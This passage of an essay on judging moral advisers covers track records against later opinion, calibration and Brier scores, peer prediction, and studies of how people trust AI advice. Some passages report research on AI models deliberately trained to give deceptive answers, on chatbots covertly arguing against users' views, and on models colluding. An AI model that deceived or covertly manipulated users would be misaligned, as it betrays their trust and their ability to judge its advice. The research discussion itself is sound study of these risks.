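A fair scorer would list all the positions a thinker took, including the failures, and compare the thinker's record with those of other people who disagreed with their contemporaries equally often. To see why both steps matter, suppose a society has a conventional view on each of 100 moral questions. Two centuries later, most people have reversed 20 of those views and kept the other 80.

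| Adviser (illustration only, invented figures) | Dissents from the conventional view | Dissents that later opinion accepts | Dissents that later opinion rejects | Agreement with later opinion on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Contrarian | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Random dissenter | 20 | 4 | 16 | 68% |
| Reformer | 20 | 12 | 8 | 84% |

The contrarian has the most hits, with 20 to the reformer's 12, but later opinion rejects everything else the contrarian believed. Total agreement with later opinion is nearly the same for the reformer and the conformist, who never questioned anything. The share of dissents that later opinion accepts is more useful. It is 60% for the reformer and would average 20% for someone who dissented on 20 questions chosen at random. A random dissenter would match the reformer's 12 hits less than once in 100,000 tries.

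But real dissents come in clusters. Someone who rejects arbitrary distinctions between groups of people will probably oppose both slavery and the subjection of women, so one idea gets counted as several successes. Vacchablogga suggests that this could explain much of Bentham's success even if utilitarianism is badly mistaken. It can't explain all of his success, since his opposition to the death penalty has little to do with arbitrary distinctions.

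Bentham also looks less exceptional beside other people of his time and place. According to the forum post on track records, the Irish parliament passed a law against cruelty to animals in 1635, and Massachusetts passed one in 1641. Humphrey Primatt published a book on the duty of mercy to animals in 1776. Bathsua Makin argued for the equality of the sexes and for women's education in the seventeenth century, and Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792. Makin died long before Bentham was born, so she reached her views without his theory. The post's author, who is not a historian, looked for similar concern for animals in Germany and found nothing earlier than 1787, when Kant was 63. Bentham and Kant may therefore have differed partly because one lived in Britain and the other in Germany.

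Fame also biases the sample. In the forum discussion of *Future-proof ethics*, one reader wonders whether the best-known utilitarians are famous partly because their ideas were later accepted. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, wrote a book attacking Mill's arguments for liberty and women's rights. Anyone who judges utilitarianism's track record by its famous supporters will probably leave him out.

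Schwitzgebel avoids this problem in another case by counting a whole group. Almost everyone now condemns Nazism, so he asks whether German philosophers resisted it better than other academics did. Martin Heidegger's support for the Nazis is notorious, but he is only one case. Of the 179 philosophers who had qualified as senior academics by 1932, 58 (32%) joined the Nazi party or one of its paramilitary organizations, the SA and the SS. Estimates of party membership among all German professors range from about 21% to 25%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign that studying philosophy made academics less likely to join the Nazis.

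Even if a thinker's score were fair, the reason for it would be unclear. Mill more or less inherited utilitarianism from his father and from Bentham, his father's friend. Bentham recalled becoming aware of the position of women at age 11, years before he worked out his utilitarian arguments about it. The theory may have produced his views, or he may have used it to defend views he already held. Schwitzgebel thinks that the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi and the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne have aged better than Kant, and neither was a utilitarian.

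Karnofsky concedes that the argument from Bentham's record is "far from a slam dunk". Utilitarians could have been ahead of their time for reasons other than utilitarianism. He thinks the record may still show that people drawn to such a theory tend to make good moral judgments. This claim is more modest, but it still rests on a handful of people, most of whom knew or read one another.

### Whether later opinion is a good answer key

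All this scoring treats later opinion as correct. Several readers of *Future-proof ethics* objected that the argument is circular, because people judge the past by their own moral views and so naturally see history as moving toward them. One reader imagines describing present sexual customs to a man from 1400. The man would see a moral collapse, and he would presumably rate Kant's views on sex highly and Bentham's very low.

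In a follow-up, *“Moral progress” vs. the simple passage of time* (2022), Karnofsky replies that he counts as progress only the changes that the reader considers improvements, whether because people reasoned better, learned more or got closer to an objective truth. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality is an improvement.

This is a reasonable way to talk about progress, but it uses the reader's own moral judgment as the standard. If she scores Bentham this way, she finds out how often he agreed with her. This has the same weakness as trusting a friend because she usually comes to agree with him.

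Some reasons to prefer later moral opinion don't depend on liking its conclusions. Later generations know more. They have stopped believing in witches, and they know how Nazism turned out. One participant in the forum discussion adds that moral change hasn't been random, since rights have spread to more and more groups. Another answers that moral concern has also narrowed, because people no longer give moral weight to ghosts or ancestors. The first replies that this change corrected a factual mistake. The exchange suggests that later opinion is most trustworthy where people changed their minds because they learned something, and least where they only came to care about different things.

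Schwitzgebel considers two accounts of how moral opinion has changed over the centuries. If it has slowly improved, then having held today's views early is evidence of good judgment. If it has shifted with no consistent direction, then a past thinker who agrees with us does so by chance. On either account, he thinks, moral opinion is unlikely to be at its peak now.

### Errors that present opinion may share

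*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two arguments that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. He assumes in both arguments that there are moral facts that a society can get wrong.

Williams argues by induction from history that it would be naive to suppose our generation is free of serious moral error. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Nearly every other society has had similar blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were acting well. Williams also expects that a generation free of serious moral error would have been raised by people who made very few such errors, whereas his own parents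 grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

The other argument counts the ways to go wrong. A society may be mistaken about abortion, animals, prisons, global poverty or what it owes to future people, and on many of these questions it could err in either direction. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that we are not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that we have avoided all 15 mistakes is then:

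0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

Williams considers this figure generous to us, because a full list would have far more than 15 items. Some mistakes also exclude each other, such as punishing criminals much too harshly and much too leniently. If all 15 excluded one another, the chance of having made none would be only 25%. But if the same habits of thought make a society right about all 15 issues or wrong about all of them, the chance of no mistake is 95%. The argument from history doesn't depend on these numbers and seems the stronger of the two.

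If we score past thinkers by their agreement with present moral opinion, errors in present opinion distort the scores. Suppose present opinion is right about 80 of the 100 questions we use. A thinker who was right about all 100 would score 80%, while one who merely shared our views would score 100%. The better judge would lose marks on the 20 questions we get wrong, which are the ones where we most need correcting. We also wouldn't notice the problem, because a correct moral view that nobody yet shares would look to us like another of the thinker's odd opinions.

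Schwitzgebel hopes that if later generations rightly condemn us, it will be for something that some people already think is wrong. He draws on the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who argues that every slave society contained people who condemned slavery, typically including the slaves. A layperson could therefore look for our errors by considering today's minority views, but she still wouldn't know which of them to believe, and most may turn out to be no better than the random dissenter's.

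### Why current AI systems have no such record

A language model can't establish a record of anticipating later moral opinion by condemning slavery. Its training text includes two centuries of books and articles that condemn slavery, so it could copy the right answer, as a philosopher could in 2019. Asking it to answer as if it were 1789 doesn't help, because it has still learned how the argument ended. On questions that are still open, such as what a daughter owes her father, there is no later opinion to compare its answers with.

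One remedy is to train a model only on text from before a cutoff date. For the *History LLMs* project, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) trained a family of four-billion-parameter models from scratch on 80 billion tokens (word fragments) of historical text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A tester could ask the 1913 model about colonial rule or votes for women and compare its answers with opinion a century later.

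The project instead aims to recover how people of the time thought. Göttlich and colleagues therefore tried to turn the models into chatbots without changing the moral views learned from the old text. A model that preserves those views well is the conformist in the table. It is useful to historians, but its agreement with later opinion would show only how little opinion had changed.

A test of moral foresight would check whether such a model, after reasoning about the arguments in its old books, moves from their average opinion toward what people later came to think. Books written before 1913 include those of Mill and Wollstonecraft, so the model could still copy dissenters who proved to be ahead of their time. But it would have to tell them apart from other reformers of the period, many of whom favored eugenics. A single misdated book or modern preface could reveal later opinions to the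 model. These models are also weak by current standards, partly because much less text survives from those years, so a poor result might show only that they reason badly.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered a much longer period in *ProgressGym*. They collected text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to make 18 models that stand in for people of different centuries. They worried that AI systems might freeze the moral opinions of the time when developers trained them. They set three tasks for methods that might prevent this: tracking changes in human values, predicting future changes, and accounting for how AI systems and people influence each other.

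ProgressGym is a tool for testing methods, and it doesn't provide a record that a layperson could use. Qiu and colleagues made the historical models by training modern ones further on old text, so some modern opinions may remain in them. Nine centuries also contain only eight century-to-century steps, a small sample for learning how moral opinion changes.

### Predicting opinion and judging well

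People defend some moral positions mainly with arguments about harm and fairness, and others more with arguments about authority, loyalty or purity. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) predicted that positions with a stronger connection to harm and fairness would gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and that those with the strongest connection would gain it fastest. Both predictions held with high accuracy in 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. The study tested the predictions against existing polls rather than future ones, and it covers one country over less than half a century.

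If the same pattern held in earlier centuries, it would explain much of Bentham's record. He argued almost entirely from harm, so opinion would have tended to move his way. The pattern could exist because harm and fairness are what really matter in morality. It could also exist because people of every political outlook accept arguments from harm and fairness, while only some accept arguments from authority or purity. Arguments that everyone accepts would tend to win over time whether or not harm and fairness were all that mattered. We can't tell from retrospective agreement which explanation is right.

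A system could forecast moral opinion very well and have no moral judgment. One participant in the discussion of *Future-proof ethics* imagines a future in which artificial wombs have replaced pregnancy. Parents raise several babies for three months, keep the one with the best temperament and sleeping habits, and have the others painlessly killed. If advisers were scored by agreement with later opinion, one that foresaw this custom and called it murder would eventually score worse than one that foresaw it equally clearly and approved of it.

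A tester could separate the two abilities by asking a system both what most people will think in 50 years and what is right. If the two answers always match, the system may be using its forecast as its moral judgment. The woman could ask both questions too. If the system predicts that by 2080 most people will think promises like hers aren't binding, she would still have to ask whether those people will be right.

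### When the adviser moves the opinion that scores it

Bentham and Mill influenced later opinion, so they caused some of our agreement with them. An AI system could influence opinion far more, because it can argue with a great many people individually. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

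A chatbot's influence on people's opinions seems to depend heavily on whether it argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. This is reassuring about hidden influence, at least over eight weeks and on an economic question. It is less reassuring about moral advice, because a person who asks a chatbot whether something is wrong and then disputes the answer is inviting it to argue openly.

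Even a modest influence on public opinion could change a system's track record. Suppose 46% of the public accept the system's verdict on some question. If half the public consult the system, and this raises acceptance among them by ten percentage points, overall acceptance rises to 51% and the verdict becomes the majority view. Anyone who later scored the system against public opinion would mistake its influence for foresight.

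A system could also raise its score by preventing moral opinion from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ProgressGym, describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from text that those users write. It reports that, in records of real conversations, the variety of ideas fell after new versions of GPT came out. The loop would produce such a fall, though something else could have caused it. If such a loop stopped moral opinion from changing, the conformist's agreement with later opinion would rise from 80% to 100%, and no reformer's dissent would ever match later opinion.

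Developers could make the record somewhat more reliable by publishing each system's moral verdicts with their dates, then comparing the later opinions of people who had used the system with those of people who hadn't. The two groups would probably differ in other ways, and the system could still influence nonusers through friends who used it. The comparison would also take decades, which is too long to help the woman decide about her father.

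## Measurements of calibrated uncertainty on moral questions

Unlike agreement with later opinion, calibration is something a developer could measure without waiting a century, provided there was something to measure it against.

### The Brier score and its parts

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each yes-or-no question is scored as the squared difference between the probability the adviser gave to "yes" and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

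The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calculating calibration error and discrimination requires grouping the questions by the probability the adviser gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and its share of yes answers. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of yes answers and the overall share, so it is high when the adviser can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of yes answers, and it depends only on the questions.

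Suppose three advisers answer the same 100 questions, and the answer to half of them is yes.

| Adviser (invented figures) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% to 50 questions (40 are yes) and 20% to the rest (10 are yes) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Says 99% and 1% to the same two groups | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

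The first two advisers are both perfectly calibrated, so only their discrimination scores show which is worth consulting. The overconfident adviser is badly calibrated but still beats the one who always says 50%. A user who learned to read its "99%" as 80% and its "1%" as 20% would get everything the better adviser offers. Relabeling would not help with an adviser who can't tell the cases apart.

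A Brier score can also be low because the questions are easy. If the answer to 95 of 100 questions is yes, an adviser who says 95% every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between any of them. A developer could get a similar score by testing a system mostly on whether theft and cruelty are wrong.

### Counting right answers without a key

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, separates calibration from its other examples because calibration requires an answer key. Comparing a model's answers with one another can show whether they are consistent, but checking whether they are correct requires an outside source of truth.

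Using reference verdicts as the key makes the count possible but can distort it in either direction. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time when it says 95%. Suppose also that the majority of a panel is right about 80% of the same yes-or-no questions, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system matches the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%

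A perfectly calibrated system would therefore look overconfident by 18 points. A system that had learned the panel's verdicts and always reported 99% confidence would match nearly all of them and look well calibrated, although it was right only 80% of the time. The second distortion is probably more common, because developers train their systems on human judgments.

### What a hedge can mean

The system might tell the woman that it is only 30% confident that she should break the promise. That figure could reflect uncertainty about the facts or about which moral view is right. The system might also have no such uncertainty and be reporting that most people would keep the promise.

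Suppose the system gives a 40% chance to the view that the promise binds her whatever happens, and a 60% chance to the view that she should break it if, and only if, the broken nights are harming her son. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they are harming him, its confidence that she should break the promise is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the boy's teachers convinced it that he was being harmed, its confidence would rise to 60%. No further fact about him could raise it higher, because the remaining doubt is about promises. If the 30% were a report of what people think, talking to the teachers might not change it.

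*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) studies how well AI models recognize moral themes in posts and news articles. Its statistical model separates disagreement among nearly 700 human annotators from uncertainty about how well each AI model does in a given area, rather than treating the majority's label as the truth. The AI models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. But recognizing that a text is about loyalty is much easier than deciding whether somebody was disloyal.

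These kinds of doubt call for different responses. The woman can investigate a factual doubt, but she has to think through a doubt about promises. Learning that others disagree may only show her that the question is hard. "It depends" could refer to any of these doubts, so she should ask the system which one applies.

### Predicting how people will divide

A forecast that 70% of a panel of ethicists will call an act permissible is easy to check by asking them. A system that makes such forecasts accurately could warn people when ethicists disagree about their question. But its accuracy would not show which side is right, and the same is true of a system that forecasts future moral opinion.

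Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured something close to this on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They used an AI model to rewrite each dilemma without the forum's distinctive language. Then they asked models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as humans had given, and compared the share of model verdicts that found the conduct acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did. The shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for Claude models. Pooling verdicts from several models reduced the gap to 22.

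The gap was small where people nearly all agreed, but where they split almost evenly, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models. For example, a model that favored one side of an evenly split dilemma 84% of the time would have a 34-point gap. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

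A model, like a judge, could give the same verdict every time and still be able to predict that people would disagree about it. Russo and colleagues sampled the models' own verdicts but did not ask the models to forecast how people would split. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks such questions separately. It describes someone who witnesses wrongdoing by a person they may be close to, then asks models whether reporting it is right, what people would do, and what the model would decide.

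Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, examined the probabilities inside 32 open models as they chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Confidence depended more on the model than on the subject of the dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, while Llama models tended to be hesitant throughout. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. If a model's confidence hardly varies between easy and hard questions, a user can't use it to tell which questions are hard.

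Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain by randomly switching off parts of their attention mechanism, which controls how a model relates words to one another. At the higher of the two rates they tried, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences. Kwon and colleagues suggest that reducing models' confidence could improve alignment with people in morally complex cases. But random noise contains no moral information, so the models more likely moved closer because average human preferences are fairly moderate, and anything that weakens a model's extreme preferences tends to bring it closer to them.

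### Indecision about who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models express indecision about which of two patients should get the one available kidney. The patients may differ in age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many children depend on them. The researchers gave 14 pairs of patients from an earlier human study to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and ran the set 60 times with each model.

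People chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues report that the corresponding figure for eight models, how often each departed from its own usual choice, ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This compares many people with one model answering many times, so the spread in the human answers might come entirely from people who disagreed with each other but each felt sure. Dickerson and colleagues answer that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters. That is a good reason for the hospital to worry about losing the variety of human opinion, but it doesn't show that the models were more certain than a typical person.

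In another experiment, people and models could also choose to flip a coin, an option that comes closer to measuring one person's uncertainty. People used it across nearly all the pairs, while most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with "I need more information", which suggests doubt about the facts, or with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", which suggest a conflict of values. Models rarely chose any of these either. Even the coin flip is an ambiguous measure of uncertainty, because someone who is certain that two patients have equal claims might choose it to be fair.

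Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin instead of deciding. None of the models flipped a coin before training, but they did so often afterward. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Human hesitation is partly random, so no model could have predicted all of it. Still, like the answers of an adviser who says "50%" too freely, the models' coin flips were a poor guide to which cases people found hard.

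Increasing the randomness of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had an even cruder effect. At the highest setting, both chose the coin almost every time they gave a clear answer, but many of their other responses were gibberish. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may hesitate more often or in more appropriate cases.

### Predicting one's own later view

A system can also forecast its own verdict. A tester asks it how likely it is to hold the same view after long reflection, lets it reflect, and counts how often its view stays the same. The tester scores the forecasts against the system's later answers, so the test doesn't require knowing which moral view is correct.

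Under a rule of probability theory called the martingale property, a rational person's current confidence should equal the confidence they expect to have later, on average. If the woman is 60% confident tonight that she should keep the promise, but expects to be 80% confident after sleeping on it, she should be 80% confident already. Nobody should be able to predict from her current confidence whether it will rise or fall.

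He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models follow this rule. They had a separate model read each stage of a model's reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim. They then fitted a line through the results:

change in confidence = M × starting confidence + constant

M is zero if the model follows the rule. A positive M means that the stronger a view is at the start, the more it tends to gain. When six models reasoned step by step, M averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on value-laden questions from a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. With an M of 0.103, a claim that starts at 80% gains about five points more at each step of reasoning than one that starts at 30%.

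He et al. found that models with a larger M also had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. Nobody can run that check on the value-laden questions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made models less entrenched when forecasting but not when discussing values.

A model may get a positive M because it collected arguments for its opening view and ignored the others, as He and colleagues suspect, or because it opened too cautiously and then moved to the confidence its evidence had supported all along. In both cases, its first stated confidence is a poor guide to its last. An M of zero doesn't prove good judgment, because a system that never changed its mind would also score zero.

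### Whether calibration on facts carries over

Developers can use the usual methods to measure calibration on the factual parts of a dilemma, such as an elderly parent's risk of a serious fall. But even on questions with known answers, models are often poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they, like people, are overconfident on average. *Position* cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. The way a tester asks for a confidence level also matters. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a confidence threshold that works with one prompt may not work with another, so a user who phrases the request differently from the tester can't assume that the published record applies.

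A system could be well calibrated on facts but not on moral questions. We can't test this directly without an answer key for the moral questions, but Kim and Flanigan provide some indirect evidence. They took answers that matched the benchmark and in which models had more than 90% confidence, then told the models that experts or a majority disagreed. The models abandoned 19.3% of these answers on factual questions and 41.2% on moral ones. If this level of confidence meant the same thing in both domains, we would expect the two rates to be about equal.

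Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory. It covers six models, and a difference this large could arise by chance about 8% of the time. Models might also have better reason to defer to a majority on some moral questions than on factual ones. The evidence is limited, but it counts against assuming that a good record on facts carries over to moral questions.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

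Peer prediction is a way to score answers when nobody has the key. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model, called the source, answers a question. Another, called the expert, estimates the probability of the answer that a third model, the target, has given. It does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is:

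log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 60%, the source scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If it lowers the estimate to 20%, the source scores log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. A source that answers every question with "that's a personal decision" leaves the estimate at 40% and scores zero, so the method doesn't reward constant hedging.

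If all the models start with the same beliefs about how one another's answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that a version of this result holds approximately when the models start with different beliefs, as long as there are enough of them and they come from the same varied population.

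They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a much larger model to judge the answers worked less well. This is encouraging for the prospect of using a weak judge to assess a strong adviser, but all 37,079 questions in the dataset had checkable answers, which the researchers hid during training and used afterward to measure accuracy.

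In arithmetic, honest and competent answers predict each other mainly because they are true. Moral answers might predict each other because the advisers had similar upbringings or, in the case of AI systems, learned from much the same text. If every model swapped "permissible" and "impermissible", and the expert knew this, the models' answers would predict one another just as well. The proofs also don't cover models that collude.

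Peer prediction might also undervalue someone who is right before everyone else. A critic of slavery in a slave-trading port in 1700 would score well only if her answer helped the expert predict what her neighbors said. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can often help in this way, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. The critic might help by explaining why her neighbors found slavery acceptable, but just saying that slavery was wrong probably wouldn't be enough.

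### Contradictions that need no key

Some failures of calibration can be detected without an answer key or a panel. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an act is permissible, but a 60% chance that the same act is impermissible when someone rewords the question. If the act must be one or the other, the two answers are inconsistent, because the second implies only a 40% chance that the act is permissible.

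The model would have scored better by answering 55% both times. If the act is permissible, its answers of 70% and 40% have an average Brier score of (0.09 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.225, while 55% scores 0.2025. If the act is impermissible, the scores are 0.325 and 0.3025. The contradiction worsens the model's score by 0.0225 in both cases, so a tester can show that its probabilities are worse than they need to be without knowing whether the act is permissible.

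Removing the contradiction doesn't make the answers right. A slaveholder who gave a 99% chance that slavery was permissible and a 1% chance that it was not would be coherent.

A model's uncertainty may also show up as variation between its answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the same unaltered dilemmas several times and measured how much their verdicts varied. Rewording a dilemma tended to change a model's verdict more often when its verdicts on the original wording had varied more. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for a DeepSeek model, so this variation is a useful but weak warning sign.

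Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the same kidney patient when Dickerson and colleagues repeated a question. But when they described the two patients in the opposite order, its choice changed in 36% of the pairs, all of which differed in the number of dependents. Its consistency on the original wording was therefore weak evidence of how firmly it weighed a patient's dependents.

The woman can check for the same kind of contradiction by asking in one conversation how likely it is that breaking her promise would be wrong, and in another how likely it is that breaking it would be permissible. If the two figures add up to 130%, at least one of them would have to change by at least 15 points to make them consistent. If they add up to 100%, she still has to find out whether the system is unsure about her son, about promises or about what other people would say.

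## Experiments on how laypeople use accuracy, confidence and agreement

A good track record is of little use if people ignore it or trust a system for some other reason, such as the length of its explanations. To study how people decide whether to trust an AI system, researchers give them questions with known answers and count how often they accept the system's right and wrong answers. Most moral questions don't have known answers, so the evidence comes from subjects such as trivia, physics and speed dating, and some of it applies to moral advice better than the rest.

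### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,994 American online workers details of 40 real speed dates and asked them to predict whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each answer, the workers saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and others that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

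People followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Halfway through, everyone saw a screen showing their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy mattered much less, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

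After seeing the screen, people in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had heard that it was 95% accurate and now saw that it had scored only 80%. They seem to have compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994. In a smaller experiment, some people heard that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. Those who had scored below 55% did not trust it significantly more afterward, so people may trust a model somewhat less than they otherwise would if it falls far short of its advertised accuracy.

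These results seem to conflict with those of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who reported in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans do. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues showed people only total scores and never revealed which predictions were wrong. A chatbot's user sees individual answers but no totals. One answer that appalls her could end her trust in the system, and she would have no score showing that she makes more mistakes than it does.

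People in these experiments trusted a model more when they saw evidence that it was more accurate, but they based their trust on very little evidence. If a model gets 16 out of 20 predictions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly lose trust in an accurate model because of a few early mistakes.

For moral advice, the stated accuracy is the bigger worry. In the speed-dating task, it influenced people less once they had experience with the model, but a developer could advertise a score like Delphi's 92.1% and users would have no comparable experience to weigh against it. A fair feedback screen for moral advice would also have to tell people how often their own moral judgments had been wrong.

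### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people do without such a screen. They gave 301 people a similar speed-dating task and never told them how well they or the model were doing. For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer. They made three versions of the model, which gave the popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. The versions therefore differed in how often they agreed with people, but all three were right 70% of the time.

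The last ten cases were hard to judge, and all three versions of the model made identical predictions on them. People who had worked with the most agreeable version switched from their own answers to the model's more often than people who had worked with the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. This difference appeared both on cases the model got right and on cases it got wrong. People who had worked with the most agreeable version also rated the model as more accurate and more competent.

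The popular answer was wrong in six of the 20 confident cases. A model that got all 20 right would have agreed with people only 70% of the time, so by this test it would have looked worse than the version that repeated all six mistakes.

Lu and Yin then ran the experiment with 466 new people and revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People followed the more accurate model more often, and higher agreement no longer made them rely on the model more. This suggests that people use agreement as a substitute for a track record and mostly stop using it once they know the track record.

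People rarely see an adviser's track record on moral questions, so the habit of judging advisers by whether they agree with one's own confident opinions matters more there than in most fields. People can learn the same evening that they were wrong about a speed date, but someone who is confidently wrong about what she owes her father may never find out, and she will go on marking down every adviser who disagrees with her. Nguyen argued that people with bad judgment choose bad advisers in this way, and Lu and Yin's participants did much the same without any encouragement.

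Testing an adviser on cases where you are sure can be reasonable. Nguyen recommends something close to it, and Lu and Yin point out that it works well if you are usually right when you feel sure and if your mistakes are independent of the adviser's. Most people probably meet the first condition on questions such as whether torture for fun is wrong. The second is harder to meet with an AI system, because developers train these systems on human judgments, so a system may well have learned its user's mistakes.

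A high published score for agreement with reference verdicts might stop a user from noticing that the system keeps contradicting things she has good reason to believe. This could happen if people drop their own comparisons once they have an official figure, as they largely did in the speed-dating task. Lu and Yin worry more generally that people who rely on a measured accuracy will overlook useful evidence in their own disagreements with a model.

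In another experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied whether people felt sure or unsure in the cases where the model agreed with them, and did the same for the cases where it disagreed. When the model contradicted people on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about, but there was no significant difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. Someone who finds most moral questions about her father baffling, and is relieved that the system shares her leanings, might therefore not react strongly enough when it contradicts something she knows.

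### Advice that people already expect

Agreement can also affect how people judge a single piece of advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read conversations in which fictional patients asked for help from an adviser described as a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some participants read advice most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room at once with chest discomfort. Others read unexpected advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Landrum and colleagues describe the unexpected advice as accurate.

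On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 on average and that of the unexpected advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 for chest discomfort and 0.20 for a question about diet and cholesterol, where less was at stake. It did not vary significantly with the source of the advice. Participants also rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53) than ChatGPT's (3.21) or the AI nurse's (3.13). Describing an AI system as a medical specialist therefore did not raise its ratings.

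People may have been right to rate the unexpected advice lower. Surprising advice is probably wrong more often than unsurprising advice, and a patient who mistakes a heart attack for heartburn may die, which is far worse than losing an afternoon to the opposite mistake. The experiment shows that people gave weight to their expectations, but it can't show that they gave them too much weight.

This is a problem for moral advice, because advice a person already expects can't correct her. The woman with the promise got an answer she had not expected, on a question with high stakes. If people treat moral advice as they treated the advice about chest discomfort, they will be less inclined to trust an answer like this, whether or not it is right.

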